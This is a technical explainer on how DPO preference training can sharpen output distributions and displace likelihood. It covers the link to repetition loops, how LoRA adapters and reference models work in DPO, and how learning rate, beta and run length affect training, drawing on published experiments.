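For example, suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step of size one, applied directly to the logits, lowers the probability of the last token.

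| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.683 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.253 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.062 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

Only A's probability rises, by 0.083. D started at 0.01 and lost 0.008, which accounts for about a tenth of A's gain. The rest came from B and C, which were never rejected in training.

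For a small step, the rule is that a token other than the rejected one gains only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_l$$

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.45, so A gains while B and C lose. The threshold is high when one token dominates the distribution and the rejected token is rare. If training pushes down A instead, the right-hand side is negative and every other token gains. The probabilities become 0.439, 0.442, 0.108 and 0.011, a flatter distribution than before. Training therefore concentrates probability when it pushes down an unlikely token and spreads it out when the token is likely.

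Ren and Sutherland proved that, in a simple classifier with fixed input features, the rejected option always loses probability and the most likely of the other options always gains it. They describe their other findings as trends, such as the squeeze being stronger when the rejected option is already unlikely.

DPO also pushes up the chosen response, which can cancel the effect. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same context, the combined gradient raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's logit, and leaves the others unchanged. In a real preference pair, this happens only at the first token where the responses differ. After that, each response has its own context, and pushing down the rejected response can squeeze probability towards the most likely token in its context. Ren and Sutherland leave open how the two pushes interact across a whole response.

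### From a sharper distribution to a repetition loop

To check whether squeezing occurs in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained four Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and two Qwen1.5 models (0.5 and 1.8 billion) on 5,000 preference pairs at a time. They mention no adapter, so this was probably full-parameter DPO. During training, they tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of text, including the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and scrambled words.

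In the DPO run they discuss most closely, all of these eventually became less likely. They then fed the model each chosen response and recorded the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at every position. The sum over the response rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. For a 100-token response, that would mean the typical probability of the top-ranked token rose from about 32% to 53%. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses by less, from −130 to −90, even though it trains on them directly.

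This is good evidence that DPO sharpened the distribution, but the link to repetition is a hypothesis. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a model that is more certain of its top choices may more easily repeat phrases, which they call the "repeater" phenomenon.

This is plausible because the probabilities of the tokens in a loop multiply. Suppose a model is repeating a 20-token loop, and the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.60 at each position, like token A above. If that probability rises to 0.683 at every position, another full copy becomes about 13 times as likely. Three more increases of the same size would bring the probability to 0.93, and top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 would then always choose the token that continues the loop.

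However, sharpening can strengthen a loop only if the top-ranked token already continues it. In ordinary text, sharpening might equally strengthen the token that ends the response. DPO datasets also contain few loops, so sharpening learned on normal responses would have to carry over to repeated text. Ren and Sutherland measured sharpening only on normal responses.

Their direct evidence of repetition is slight. They print two degenerate outputs and say such outputs occurred under both training procedures they compared, but they don't give a rate. They excluded such outputs from a comparison of 1,000 responses per model and say this reduced the number compared only slightly, so the problem was probably uncommon. They also cite a paper by Holtzman and colleagues on the phenomenon, but it studied GPT-2 four years before DPO existed. The two looping samples that Rafailov and colleagues printed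 also fit the hypothesis, but they came from a variant without DPO's weighting.

### Repeated rounds of DPO

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeatedly training a model on its own outputs would strengthen a personality trait. For the DPO runs, they used Qwen3-4B-Instruct with rank-16 LoRA adapters. In the first cycle, they used 100 preference pairs to teach the model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, emotional tone they called "bliss". In each later cycle, the latest model wrote the chosen responses and the original model wrote the rejected ones. Training continued from the latest model, which also became the new reference model. Each cycle was a single pass over 40 to 160 pairs, and beta ranged from 0.025 to 0.4.

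The traits often grew stronger, but in the example they chose to examine for side effects, the average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth cycle. They print part of a response from a "bliss" model trained with a beta of 0.1 and 120 pairs per cycle. Almost all of its sentences are very short, such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Three of the last four begin with "Even if you don't". The response repeats sentence patterns but doesn't get stuck repeating the same text verbatim, and a GPT-4o-mini judge gave only slightly lower coherence scores.

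DPO may have caused the repetition simply by learning the style of the chosen responses and exaggerating it, without any squeezing effect. The "bliss" examples were written in short, chant-like sentences from the start, and every cycle rewarded the model for sounding more like its predecessor and less like the original model.

Roe and colleagues also estimated the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In the "lucky" runs (on superstitious optimism), it rose as the trait grew stronger, so the output became less predictable, which is the opposite of what squeezing would produce. The branching factor fell sharply in only three runs, all with a beta of 0.025 or 0.05 and at least 120 pairs per cycle. Coherence also dropped a lot in these runs, and a sharper distribution may have contributed.

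Restarting every round from the original model mostly stopped the trait from growing. This suggests that the problem comes from starting each round from the previous round's model and updating the reference model as well. The model can then drift far from the original even if each round stays close to its own reference.

The clearest loops in the study came from SFT. A Llama-3.3-70B model trained to sound hopeless repeated "I'm sorry, I'm sorry", and a Qwen model trained on "lucky" text produced little but emojis. Those runs also used rank-16 adapters, with very small datasets and a peak learning rate 15 times that of the DPO runs. SFT has no rejected response to make less likely, so repeated training on a model's own output can evidently cause loops without the squeezing effect.

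### Are off-policy pairs or weak regularisation to blame?

One reply is that these problems come from using DPO badly. Many preference datasets are off-policy, meaning people or other models wrote the responses. The model being trained may assign these responses low probability, and squeezing is strongest when DPO pushes down text that is already unlikely. On-policy responses, sampled from the model itself, should cause less squeezing. Another version of this reply is that beta is too low to keep the model near the reference.

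Ren and Sutherland's analysis supports the point about off-policy pairs. When they pushed down a likely option in a small simulated classifier, probability spread to several other likely options, but when they pushed down an unlikely one, nearly all of it went to the top option.

But on-policy data does not prevent likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues sampled both responses from the model they were training, and the refusal rate still fell sharply in both models they tested. They also trained on pairs of refusals and compliant answers from various other models, labeled by human raters. On these off-policy pairs, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not fall. The learning rate for the off-policy pairs was only a fifth as high, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of on-policy sampling. Still, it shows that on-policy sampling can create its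 own problem, because two samples from the same model are often nearly the same answer.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different causes. On-policy sampling should reduce squeezing by making the rejected response more likely at the start of training, but it can also make the preferred and rejected responses more similar. Neither team measured how often on-policy DPO produces repetition loops.

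Raising beta doesn't fully solve the problem either. Razin and colleagues saw displacement at a beta of 0.1, and the repetitive "bliss" example came from a run with the same value. But the three "lucky" runs whose coherence dropped sharply had betas of 0.05 or less, so weak regularisation probably made the damage worse.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) explains theoretically why beta has limited control over displacement. It shows that the DPO loss follows from the usual KL-penalised objective, but also from one whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that second objective, the model can move probability to any other text without penalty. The penalty on a dataset response is proportional to $t \log t$, where $t$ is its probability divided by the reference model's. This is lowest at $t = 1/e$,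 or about 0.37, so the penalty falls as the response becomes less likely, until the response has lost 63% of its probability.

If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high, the best model under this second objective gives every dataset response, including the chosen one, at most 37% of its original probability. This bound does not depend on beta, so the DPO loss alone does not rule out displacement at any beta, though a short training run may never reach this ideal optimum.

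### Training on both responses first

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO. This is meant to make the rejected responses likely enough that when DPO pushes them down, it spreads probability out instead of concentrating it.

They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 dialogue pairs. In the standard procedure, the log-probability of the top-ranked tokens climbed throughout DPO. With the extra SFT data, it dropped when DPO began and remained lower at the end. Two AI judges compared the resulting models:

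| Epochs of DPO | Win rate by ChatGPT | Win rate by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model with the extra data was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, though the judges disagree about how much. Ren and Sutherland say it also produced fewer degenerate outputs. This is the most direct support for their hypothesis, because a treatment aimed at squeezing seems to have reduced repetition. But they give no counts, and the win rates don't measure the reduction because the judges never saw the degenerate outputs.

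### Losses that counter displacement

Another approach is to change the DPO loss so that the chosen response's probability can't fall as easily, most simply by adding an SFT term for that response. When Razin and colleagues did this in their refusal experiment, the refusal rate no longer fell, but it rose less than it did after they filtered out similar pairs. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, also adds an SFT term, to keep a model that handles images from collapsing during DPO.

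DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Razin and colleagues consider it related to the SFT term, but they tested a plain SFT term, so their result is only indirect evidence about DPO-Positive. Both methods also add a setting for the strength of the extra term.

Pipano and colleagues avoid the extra setting by replacing the KL penalty with one that is lowest when a response keeps its original probability. Their loss, SquaredPO, has the same form as DPO's but divides beta by each response's probability ratio $t$:

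$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{t_w}\log t_w - \frac{\beta}{t_l}\log t_l\right)\right]$$

If the chosen response falls to 14% of its original probability, its log-ratio is −2 and its effective beta is about 7.4 times as large, so the fall raises the loss much more than in DPO. The rejected response's probability also has to fall much less to produce a low loss. With a beta of 0.1 and an unchanged chosen response, a rejected log-ratio of −3 reduces the SquaredPO loss to 0.002. DPO would need a log-ratio of about −60 to reach the same loss.

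They compared the losses by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, with a very low beta of 0.01. GPT-4 judged each trained model's summaries against those of the original model. The comparison included χPO, an earlier variant that adds a different penalty to the KL term.

| Epochs | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
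| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch of DPO, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but the extreme drops disappeared.

SquaredPO prevented the damage that long DPO training caused here, but its win rate of 51% was barely better than the original model. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so better settings might help. They measured summary quality, general benchmark performance and log-ratios, but not repetition.

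All of their runs used LoRA, so likelihood displacement can be severe even when training changes only an adapter. Without a matching full-parameter run, the results can't show whether LoRA made the displacement milder.

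## What a LoRA adapter changes in DPO training

Low-Rank Adaptation restricts how the optimiser can change the weights but leaves the DPO loss unchanged. It also allows the reference model to be kept with almost no extra memory. The claim that it limits repetition rests on indirect evidence, mostly from SFT.

### The low-rank update

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, each of which multiplies an input vector $x$ to give an output vector $W_0x$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze $W_0$ and added the product of two much thinner matrices:

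$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is small, often between 8 and 64, and alpha ($\alpha$) is a constant that the developer chooses. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into a change in the output. If all $r$ numbers are zero for some input, the adapter does not change the output for that input.

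A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in 7-billion-parameter models, has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have $4096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ entries each, so the adapter has 131,072 trainable parameters, or 0.78% of the original count. The product $BA$ is still 4096 by 4096, so it can change every entry of $W$, but it can't change them independently because every row of $BA$ is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows of $A$.

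The memory saving comes mainly from the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice, stores two running averages for each weight it trains and none for frozen weights. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank-4 adapters on two attention matrices per layer, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

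Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product is then zero, and the model behaves exactly as it did before. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, the two matrices receive

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top} G$$

While $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is also zero, so the first step changes only $B$. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and training could not begin.

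After training, a developer can add the scaled product to $W_0$ once and save the result. The merged model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting the same product recovers $W_0$.

### Choosing rank, alpha and layers

Hu and colleagues expected low ranks to work because they suspected that adapting a model to a task requires only a low-rank change to its weights. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested this by training all of Llama-2-7B's weights on Python code and measuring the change in each matrix. The rank needed to capture 90% of the variation in that change was 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA ranks. This doesn't rule out a good low-rank solution, as they point out, but ordinary training doesn't tend to find one.

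The factor $\alpha/r$ scales the adapter's effect. With Adam, changing $\alpha$ does roughly the same as changing the learning rate, so Hu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the first rank they tried and did not tune it. Dividing by $r$ reduces the need to retune when the rank changes. But with $\alpha$ fixed, it also scales down high-rank adapters, which Biderman and colleagues found hurt performance. At rank 256, an $\alpha$ of 512 gave much better results on code than 256 or 32 at every learning rate they tried. They recommend setting $\alpha$ to twice the rank.

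The developer also chooses which matrices get an adapter. Each layer of a transformer, the standard language model design, has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. Biderman and colleagues compared the options on code and found that adapting attention alone did worse than adapting the MLPs alone or adapting both. Most of the benefit of adapting both came from the MLPs.

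Published DPO runs differ widely in these settings. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used rank 16 and an alpha of 32, on attention matrices only. *OI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how easily a model is swayed by misleading answer options, used rank 64 and an alpha of 16, on both attention and MLP matrices. Both used a beta of 0.1. The second adapter has four times the rank of the first but one-eighth the scaling factor (0.25 compared with 2), so rank alone is a poor guide to how much an adapter changes a model.

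### One DPO step with an adapter

For each batch of preference pairs, the training software does the following:

1. It runs the model with the adapter on and adds up the token log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses.
2. It switches the adapter off and runs the same text again. This gives the reference model's log-probabilities.
3. It subtracts the second set from the first to get the log-ratios, and computes the margin and the loss.
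4. It computes the gradient. The calculation passes back through the frozen weights, but only $A$ and $B$ receive gradients.
5. The optimiser updates $A$ and $B$.

Switching the adapter off removes $BA$ and leaves the model exactly as it was before DPO, because $W_0$ never changes. The documentation of *disable_adapter*, a function in PyTorch's library for fine-tuning language models, gives this as an example use.

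Full-parameter DPO overwrites the original weights, so it needs either a second copy of the model or log-probabilities saved in advance. At two bytes per weight, a second copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes. Glória-Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) used the adapter method for this reason in *Plan-Grounded Large Language Models for Dual Goal Conversational Settings*, and ran DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters on a single 40-gigabyte processor.

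Switching off the adapter to get the reference model saves memory but not time, since the software still has to process both responses twice, once with the adapter on and once with it off. The adapter has to stay separate from the frozen weights during training, because a merged adapter can't be switched off.

At the first step, $BA$ is zero, so the passes with and without the adapter give the same output and the loss must be 0.693. If the first logged loss is clearly different from this, the reference model is probably not the model that training started from.

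### When SFT also used an adapter

Developers often run SFT with an adapter as well. The reference model should then be $W_0$ plus the SFT adapter. If DPO continues to train that same adapter, switching it off to compute the reference outputs also removes the effect of SFT. The software then compares the model with the original base model, so the log-ratios include everything that SFT changed.

Suppose SFT raised the log-probability of a chosen response by 30 and that of the rejected response by 20. With the wrong reference, the pair starts DPO with a margin of 10. At a beta of 0.1, its weight in the gradient is 0.27 instead of 0.5. At a beta of 0.4, its weight is 0.018, so the pair has almost no influence on training, even though the model has not yet learned anything from its preference label. If SFT raised the log-probability of the rejected response more, the margin starts out negative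 and the pair gets more weight than it should.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes three ways to keep the SFT model as the reference when SFT also used an adapter. The first is to load the whole model twice, each time with the SFT adapter, which works but is very inefficient. The second is to merge the SFT adapter into the base weights and train a new adapter on top, so that switching off the new adapter gives the SFT model. The third is to load the SFT adapter twice under different names, train one copy and keep the other frozen as part of the reference. This needs memory for only one extra adapter.

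Glória-Silva and colleagues compared a new adapter with a reused one for DPO while building an assistant that guides people through recipes. They first ran SFT with rank-64 adapters on about 97,000 dialogue turns. They then ran DPO with a beta of 0.4, either training the SFT adapter further or merging it into the model and training a new one. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

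| Model | After SFT | DPO, reused adapter | DPO, fresh adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 66.53 | 56.72 | 59.97 |
| DollyV2-3B | 69.05 | 53.39 | 63.22 |

The fresh adapter did better on both models, by almost 10 points on the larger one. The ranking was the same on BERTScore, which compares meaning as well as wording.

All the DPO models scored lower on ROUGE-L than the SFT models they started from. They were not necessarily worse assistants, since GPT-4 compared answers with the reference dialogues and rated the DPO models with fresh adapters above the SFT models. ROUGE-L penalises any departure from the reference wording, so part of the gap between fresh and reused adapters may also come from differences in wording.

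The paper doesn't explain the gap or state which reference model was used with the reused adapters. If the software obtained the reference by switching the adapter off, the wrong reference model is an obvious possible cause. Continued training may also have overwritten some of what the adapter learned in SFT, whereas merging stores that knowledge in frozen weights. The results don't show which explanation is right, but merging the SFT adapter and training a fresh one avoids both problems.

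### The argument that LoRA limits repetition

A model's ability to write ordinary text depends on a large share of its weights, while a preference dataset covers only a narrow range of text. Full-parameter DPO can change a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix in up to 4,096 independent directions to fit that dataset, while a rank-16 adapter is limited to 16. The argument is that this limit makes training less likely to disrupt how the model writes text unrelated to the preference pairs, so the model should keep more of its general fluency and get stuck in fewer repetition loops.

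The argument holds only if LoRA keeps the model closer to the original and if staying closer prevents loops. A fair amount of evidence supports the first condition, but it comes from measurements of forgetting and diversity and doesn't include counts of loops.

The best-known evidence that LoRA forgets less than full-parameter training comes from Biderman and colleagues. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics with each method and measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of commonsense and science knowledge. After SFT on code, the full-parameter model scored 0.414 and a rank-64 LoRA model scored 0.509. After further pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code instead of SFT, the full-parameter model scored 0.545 and a rank-256 LoRA model scored 0.617.

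Lower ranks forgot less but also learned less. On a Python programming test, the LoRA models solved 35.8% of problems at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four epochs, compared with 49.7% for full-parameter training at its best. At rank 256, LoRA reached 49.8% and still forgot less than full-parameter training. In mathematics that advantage nearly disappeared, with the rank-256 model scoring 0.567 on the forgetting tests after 16 epochs of SFT and the full-parameter model scoring 0.559.

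Biderman and colleagues also measured output diversity, which is more relevant to repetition. They generated 50 solutions to every programming problem with each model and counted the distinct ones. The base model produced the most distinct solutions, full-parameter training the fewest, and LoRA fell in between, for both correct and incorrect solutions. They caution that the count is crude, since two programs that differ only by a space count as different.

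It also measures variety across outputs, so fifty different repetition loops would get the highest possible score. The result supports the idea that LoRA preserves some of the base model's variety, but it isn't evidence that LoRA prevents loops.

All of these experiments used SFT or continued pretraining. Neither method trains the model to make rejected responses less likely, so the experiments couldn't show whether an adapter weakens the squeezing effect.

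One older report, *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), does involve preference training, using LoRA with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The model still performed well when the team removed the KL penalty from the objective, and they concluded that LoRA itself has a regularising effect. This gives the argument some support. However, PPO trains on text the model has just written, so a model that began to loop would receive low scores if the reward model penalised loops. DPO on a fixed dataset does not provide this feedback.

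### Does LoRA forget less because it learns less?

Low forgetting is an advantage only if the model also learned its task, because a model that hardly changes during training will keep most of what it knew. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small model that classifies text, on several tasks in a row. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full-parameter training and 0.6% with LoRA. However, LoRA's final average accuracy was also lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%, so some of the reduction in forgetting came from learning less.

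*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) addressed this by comparing models that fitted their new task equally well. LoRA still forgot less, so underfitting isn't the whole explanation. The paper describes LoRA's reduced forgetting as a tendency and "not a guarantee".

A newer study, *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), suggests the opposite. Liu, Wang and Zhang trained GPT-2 on mathematics, code and instruction following, and Llama-2-7B on mathematics. They used both LoRA and full-parameter training at many learning rates, and evaluated checkpoints throughout each run. When full-parameter training used the same optimiser as pretraining, they found that every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2 had a full-parameter counterpart that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. The Llama results followed the same pattern.

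When Liu and colleagues kept only the learning rate that gave each method its best task performance, as Biderman and colleagues had done, they reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA forgets less. But full-parameter training can also learn less and forget less if the developer lowers its learning rate. Comparing the methods at equal fit doesn't settle whether LoRA forgets less, because full-parameter training can reach the same fit at several learning rates and forget a different amount at each.

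They also found that higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better balance between learning and forgetting. If restricting training to fewer directions protected the model, lower ranks should have given the better balance. This suggests that the protection seen in earlier work came largely from the weights moving less. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) gives a sense of the difference between LoRA and full-parameter training. When Qwen2.5 was trained to answer in German, full-parameter training behaved like LoRA at a learning rate about eight times as high. These are again SFT results, so they weaken the main support for the argument without testing it in DPO.

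### Rank does not limit size

Rank limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, but not how far it can move in any of them. For example, a rank-one change has a single direction and can be written as $c\,ba^{\top}$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors of length 1 and $c$ can be any number.

Concentrating a change in one direction can make it more disruptive. Suppose training changes every entry of a 4096 by 4096 matrix by 0.001, with random signs. The overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is about 4.1. Because the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and they shift the output for an input vector of length 1 by at most about 0.13. A rank-one change of the same overall size can shift it by up to 4.1, or 32 times as much.

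One direction is also enough to cause a repetition loop. Nearly all hidden states point in broadly similar directions, so a rank-one change in a late layer could use their shared direction to add one token's output vector in nearly every context. That would raise the token's logit, and with a large enough $c$ the model would repeat the token forever. A low rank wouldn't prevent DPO from learning such a change, though nobody has shown that it does.

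The first training step also works much as it does without an adapter. Suppose that for an input $x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output is $\delta$. With plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the output for that same input by

$$-\eta\,\|x\|^2\,\delta \;\;\text{(full-parameter)}, \qquad -\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2\|Ax\|^2\,\delta \;\;\text{(LoRA)}$$

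The layer's output moves in the same direction with or without the adapter, including when the loss pushes down an unlikely token. Only the size of the change differs. The squeezing effect comes from the softmax, which LoRA doesn't change.

The step also affects other inputs. For a second input $x'$, the term $\|x\|^2$ becomes $x \cdot x'$ and $\|Ax\|^2$ becomes $(Ax)\cdot(Ax')$. If $x$ and $x'$ are orthogonal, the full-parameter step does not change the output for $x'$. LoRA compresses both inputs to 16 numbers, and the compressed inputs typically overlap by chance, by about a quarter of an input's overlap with itself. A low rank can therefore make unrelated contexts interfere with each other more at the start of training. This calculation covers only the first step, since $A$ changes later and Adam rescales the gradients.

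The size of that first step depends on the random numbers in $A$. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) proved that if the rows of $A$ start at right angles to each other and with length 1, the first LoRA update is no larger than the full-parameter one. The guarantee requires this initialization and applies only to the first step, so it isn't a general property of low rank.

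Any matrix can be broken down into directions, called singular vectors, each with its own strength. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA adds strong directions that the original matrix didn't have, which it calls "intruder dimensions", and that full-parameter training doesn't. The forgetting that LoRA does cause comes mostly from these few directions.

A high learning rate can also undo LoRA's advantage. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train only a small number of parameters. LoRA forgot the least in nine of twelve settings. In one of the other three, a small adapter on a Qwen model, LoRA forgot the most of the six after tuning had produced an unusually high learning rate for it.

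### Over-optimisation with rank-16 adapters

The most relevant DPO evidence comes from Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Over-optimisation is when a model's output gets worse while its training loss keeps improving. They trained several models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using rank-16 adapters on all linear layers, an alpha of 16 and a beta of 0.1. After each epoch, the model answered 805 prompts, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged its answers against those of the model before DPO.

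For every base model, DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. The loss on held-out pairs was not a useful warning sign, because the checkpoint with the lowest loss did not produce the best answers. Pipano and colleagues also used LoRA in their DPO runs and saw a similar decline. An adapter is not enough to stop DPO from damaging a model when training goes on too long.

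Neither study included a matching full-parameter run, so LoRA may still have delayed the decline or made it milder. The studies also did not count repetition loops. Barla and colleagues generated their answers with greedy decoding, which is especially prone to loops. A judge would presumably mark a looping answer as worse, so loops could account for part of the decline, but so could answers that were wrong, evasive or too long.

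Their remedy, called PEPO, also uses adapters. It splits the preference data into two to four parts and trains a separate adapter on each, with a slightly modified DPO loss. During generation, PEPO gives each candidate token the lowest probability any adapter assigns it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A token with a high probability under only one adapter therefore stays unlikely. The adapters share frozen weights, so each extra one takes little memory.

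With three adapters for the Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models, the win rate rose and then levelled off instead of falling. Every adapter still had rank 16, so the low rank can't explain the improvement over ordinary DPO. Combining the adapters probably helped, but each one was also trained on only a half or a third of the data, with correspondingly fewer steps per epoch, so shorter training may have contributed.

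## Learning rate, beta and length of training

How much DPO changes a model depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and beta, and with LoRA also on the adapter's scale. If one run changed its model much more than another did, that alone could explain why its model loops more, whether or not either run used an adapter.

### What Adam does to beta

Most DPO runs use the Adam optimiser or its close variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

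$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes five times as large, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both become five times as large, and the step stays the same.

Beta multiplies the whole DPO gradient, so raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the first gradient five times as large. Adam still takes the same first step because it normalizes the gradient's scale. Beta's remaining effect is on the margin at which the loss flattens. At a margin of 50, a pair still has 76% of its initial weight in the gradient if beta is 0.01, but only 1.3% if beta is 0.1.

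The choice of optimizer matters most when beta is very small. With plain gradient descent, a tiny beta shrinks the gradient from each pair to almost zero. Adam keeps its steps at their usual size, and the loss hardly flattens, so the model can move far from its starting point without a higher learning rate.

The cancellation is incomplete. Many developers also clip gradients, which means scaling down any gradient above a size limit before Adam uses it, and a larger beta puts more gradients over the limit. Adam also adjusts slowly. With the usual setting, $v$ averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps. Suppose the loss flattens after 100 steps and all gradients fall to a tenth of their earlier size. At step 200, $v$ still includes the early gradients, so the steps are only about 14% of their original size. If the run continues for several thousand steps, the early gradients fade from $v$ and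 the steps return almost to full size. Flattening therefore limits step size more effectively in a short run than in a long one, unless the learning rate schedule also reduces the steps.

### How far the weights can move

Since Adam changes each weight by about $\eta$ per step, $N$ steps can move a weight by roughly $\eta N$ at most. The weight moves much less if its gradient keeps changing sign.

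With LoRA, the same limit applies to the entries of $A$ and $B$, and the change in the full matrix is $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The gradients for $A$ and $B$ also contain the factor $\alpha/r$, but Adam cancels it there. Doubling $\alpha$ therefore doubles the effect of the first step, whereas plain gradient descent would quadruple it.

*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, 2025) shows that the size of the first updates depends on the product of alpha, the initial size of $A$ and the learning rate for $B$, and that the initial size of $A$ divided by $A$'s learning rate gives the number of steps $A$ needs to change substantially. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the entries of $A$ usually start between about −0.016 and 0.016. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, an entry needs about 160 steps in one direction to move by 0.016. At $5\times10^{-7}$ it needs about 31,000,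 so in most DPO runs at that rate only $B$ would change much.

While $B$ is close to zero, changes in $A$ have little effect on the model. They have more effect as $B$ grows, so the model changes faster later in a LoRA run, even at a constant learning rate.

### Settings in published runs

Recent papers use very different settings, partly because they have different aims. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) used DPO on Anthropic's dialogues as the baseline for a method that preserves variety. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to solve school mathematics problems. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) trained models that use software tools. *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) tested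 an automatic controller for beta. *BA-DPO* (2026), which studied a variant of DPO that corrects for bias, trained all the parameters of its smallest model and used LoRA for two larger ones.

| Run | Training | Learning rate | Beta | Rank, alpha | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BA-DPO*, 0.5B model | Full-parameter | $5\times10^{-7}$ | – | – | – |
| *BA-DPO*, 7B and 8B models | LoRA | $5\times10^{-6}$ | – | 32, 64 | – |
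| Pipano and colleagues | LoRA | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.01 | 16, 32 | 1–4 epochs, batches of 64 |
| Chai | LoRA, 4-bit base | $5\times10^{-6}$ | Adaptive, from 0.1 | – | 120 steps, batches of 4 |
| *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* | LoRA | $10^{-5}$ | 0.1 | 16, 16 | 5,000 steps, batches of 8 |
| Oi and colleagues | LoRA | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 1.0 | 16, – | 3 epochs |
| Plaut | LoRA | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.05 and 0.1 | 16 or 64, 32 | 1 epoch, batches of 8 |
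| *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* | LoRA | $10^{-4}$ | 0.1 | 16, 32 | 1 epoch, batches of 64 |

The LoRA learning rates differ by a factor of 200, but differences in run length partly offset this. *Diverse Preference Learning* used a tenth of the learning rate in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation*, but trained for 5,000 steps instead of about 780. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is 0.05 for the first paper, 0.08 for the second, and about 0.03 to 0.04 for Plaut's main runs. For Chai's run it is 0.0006, at most about a fiftieth of any of the others. These products are only a rough guide because they ignore warm-up and decay.

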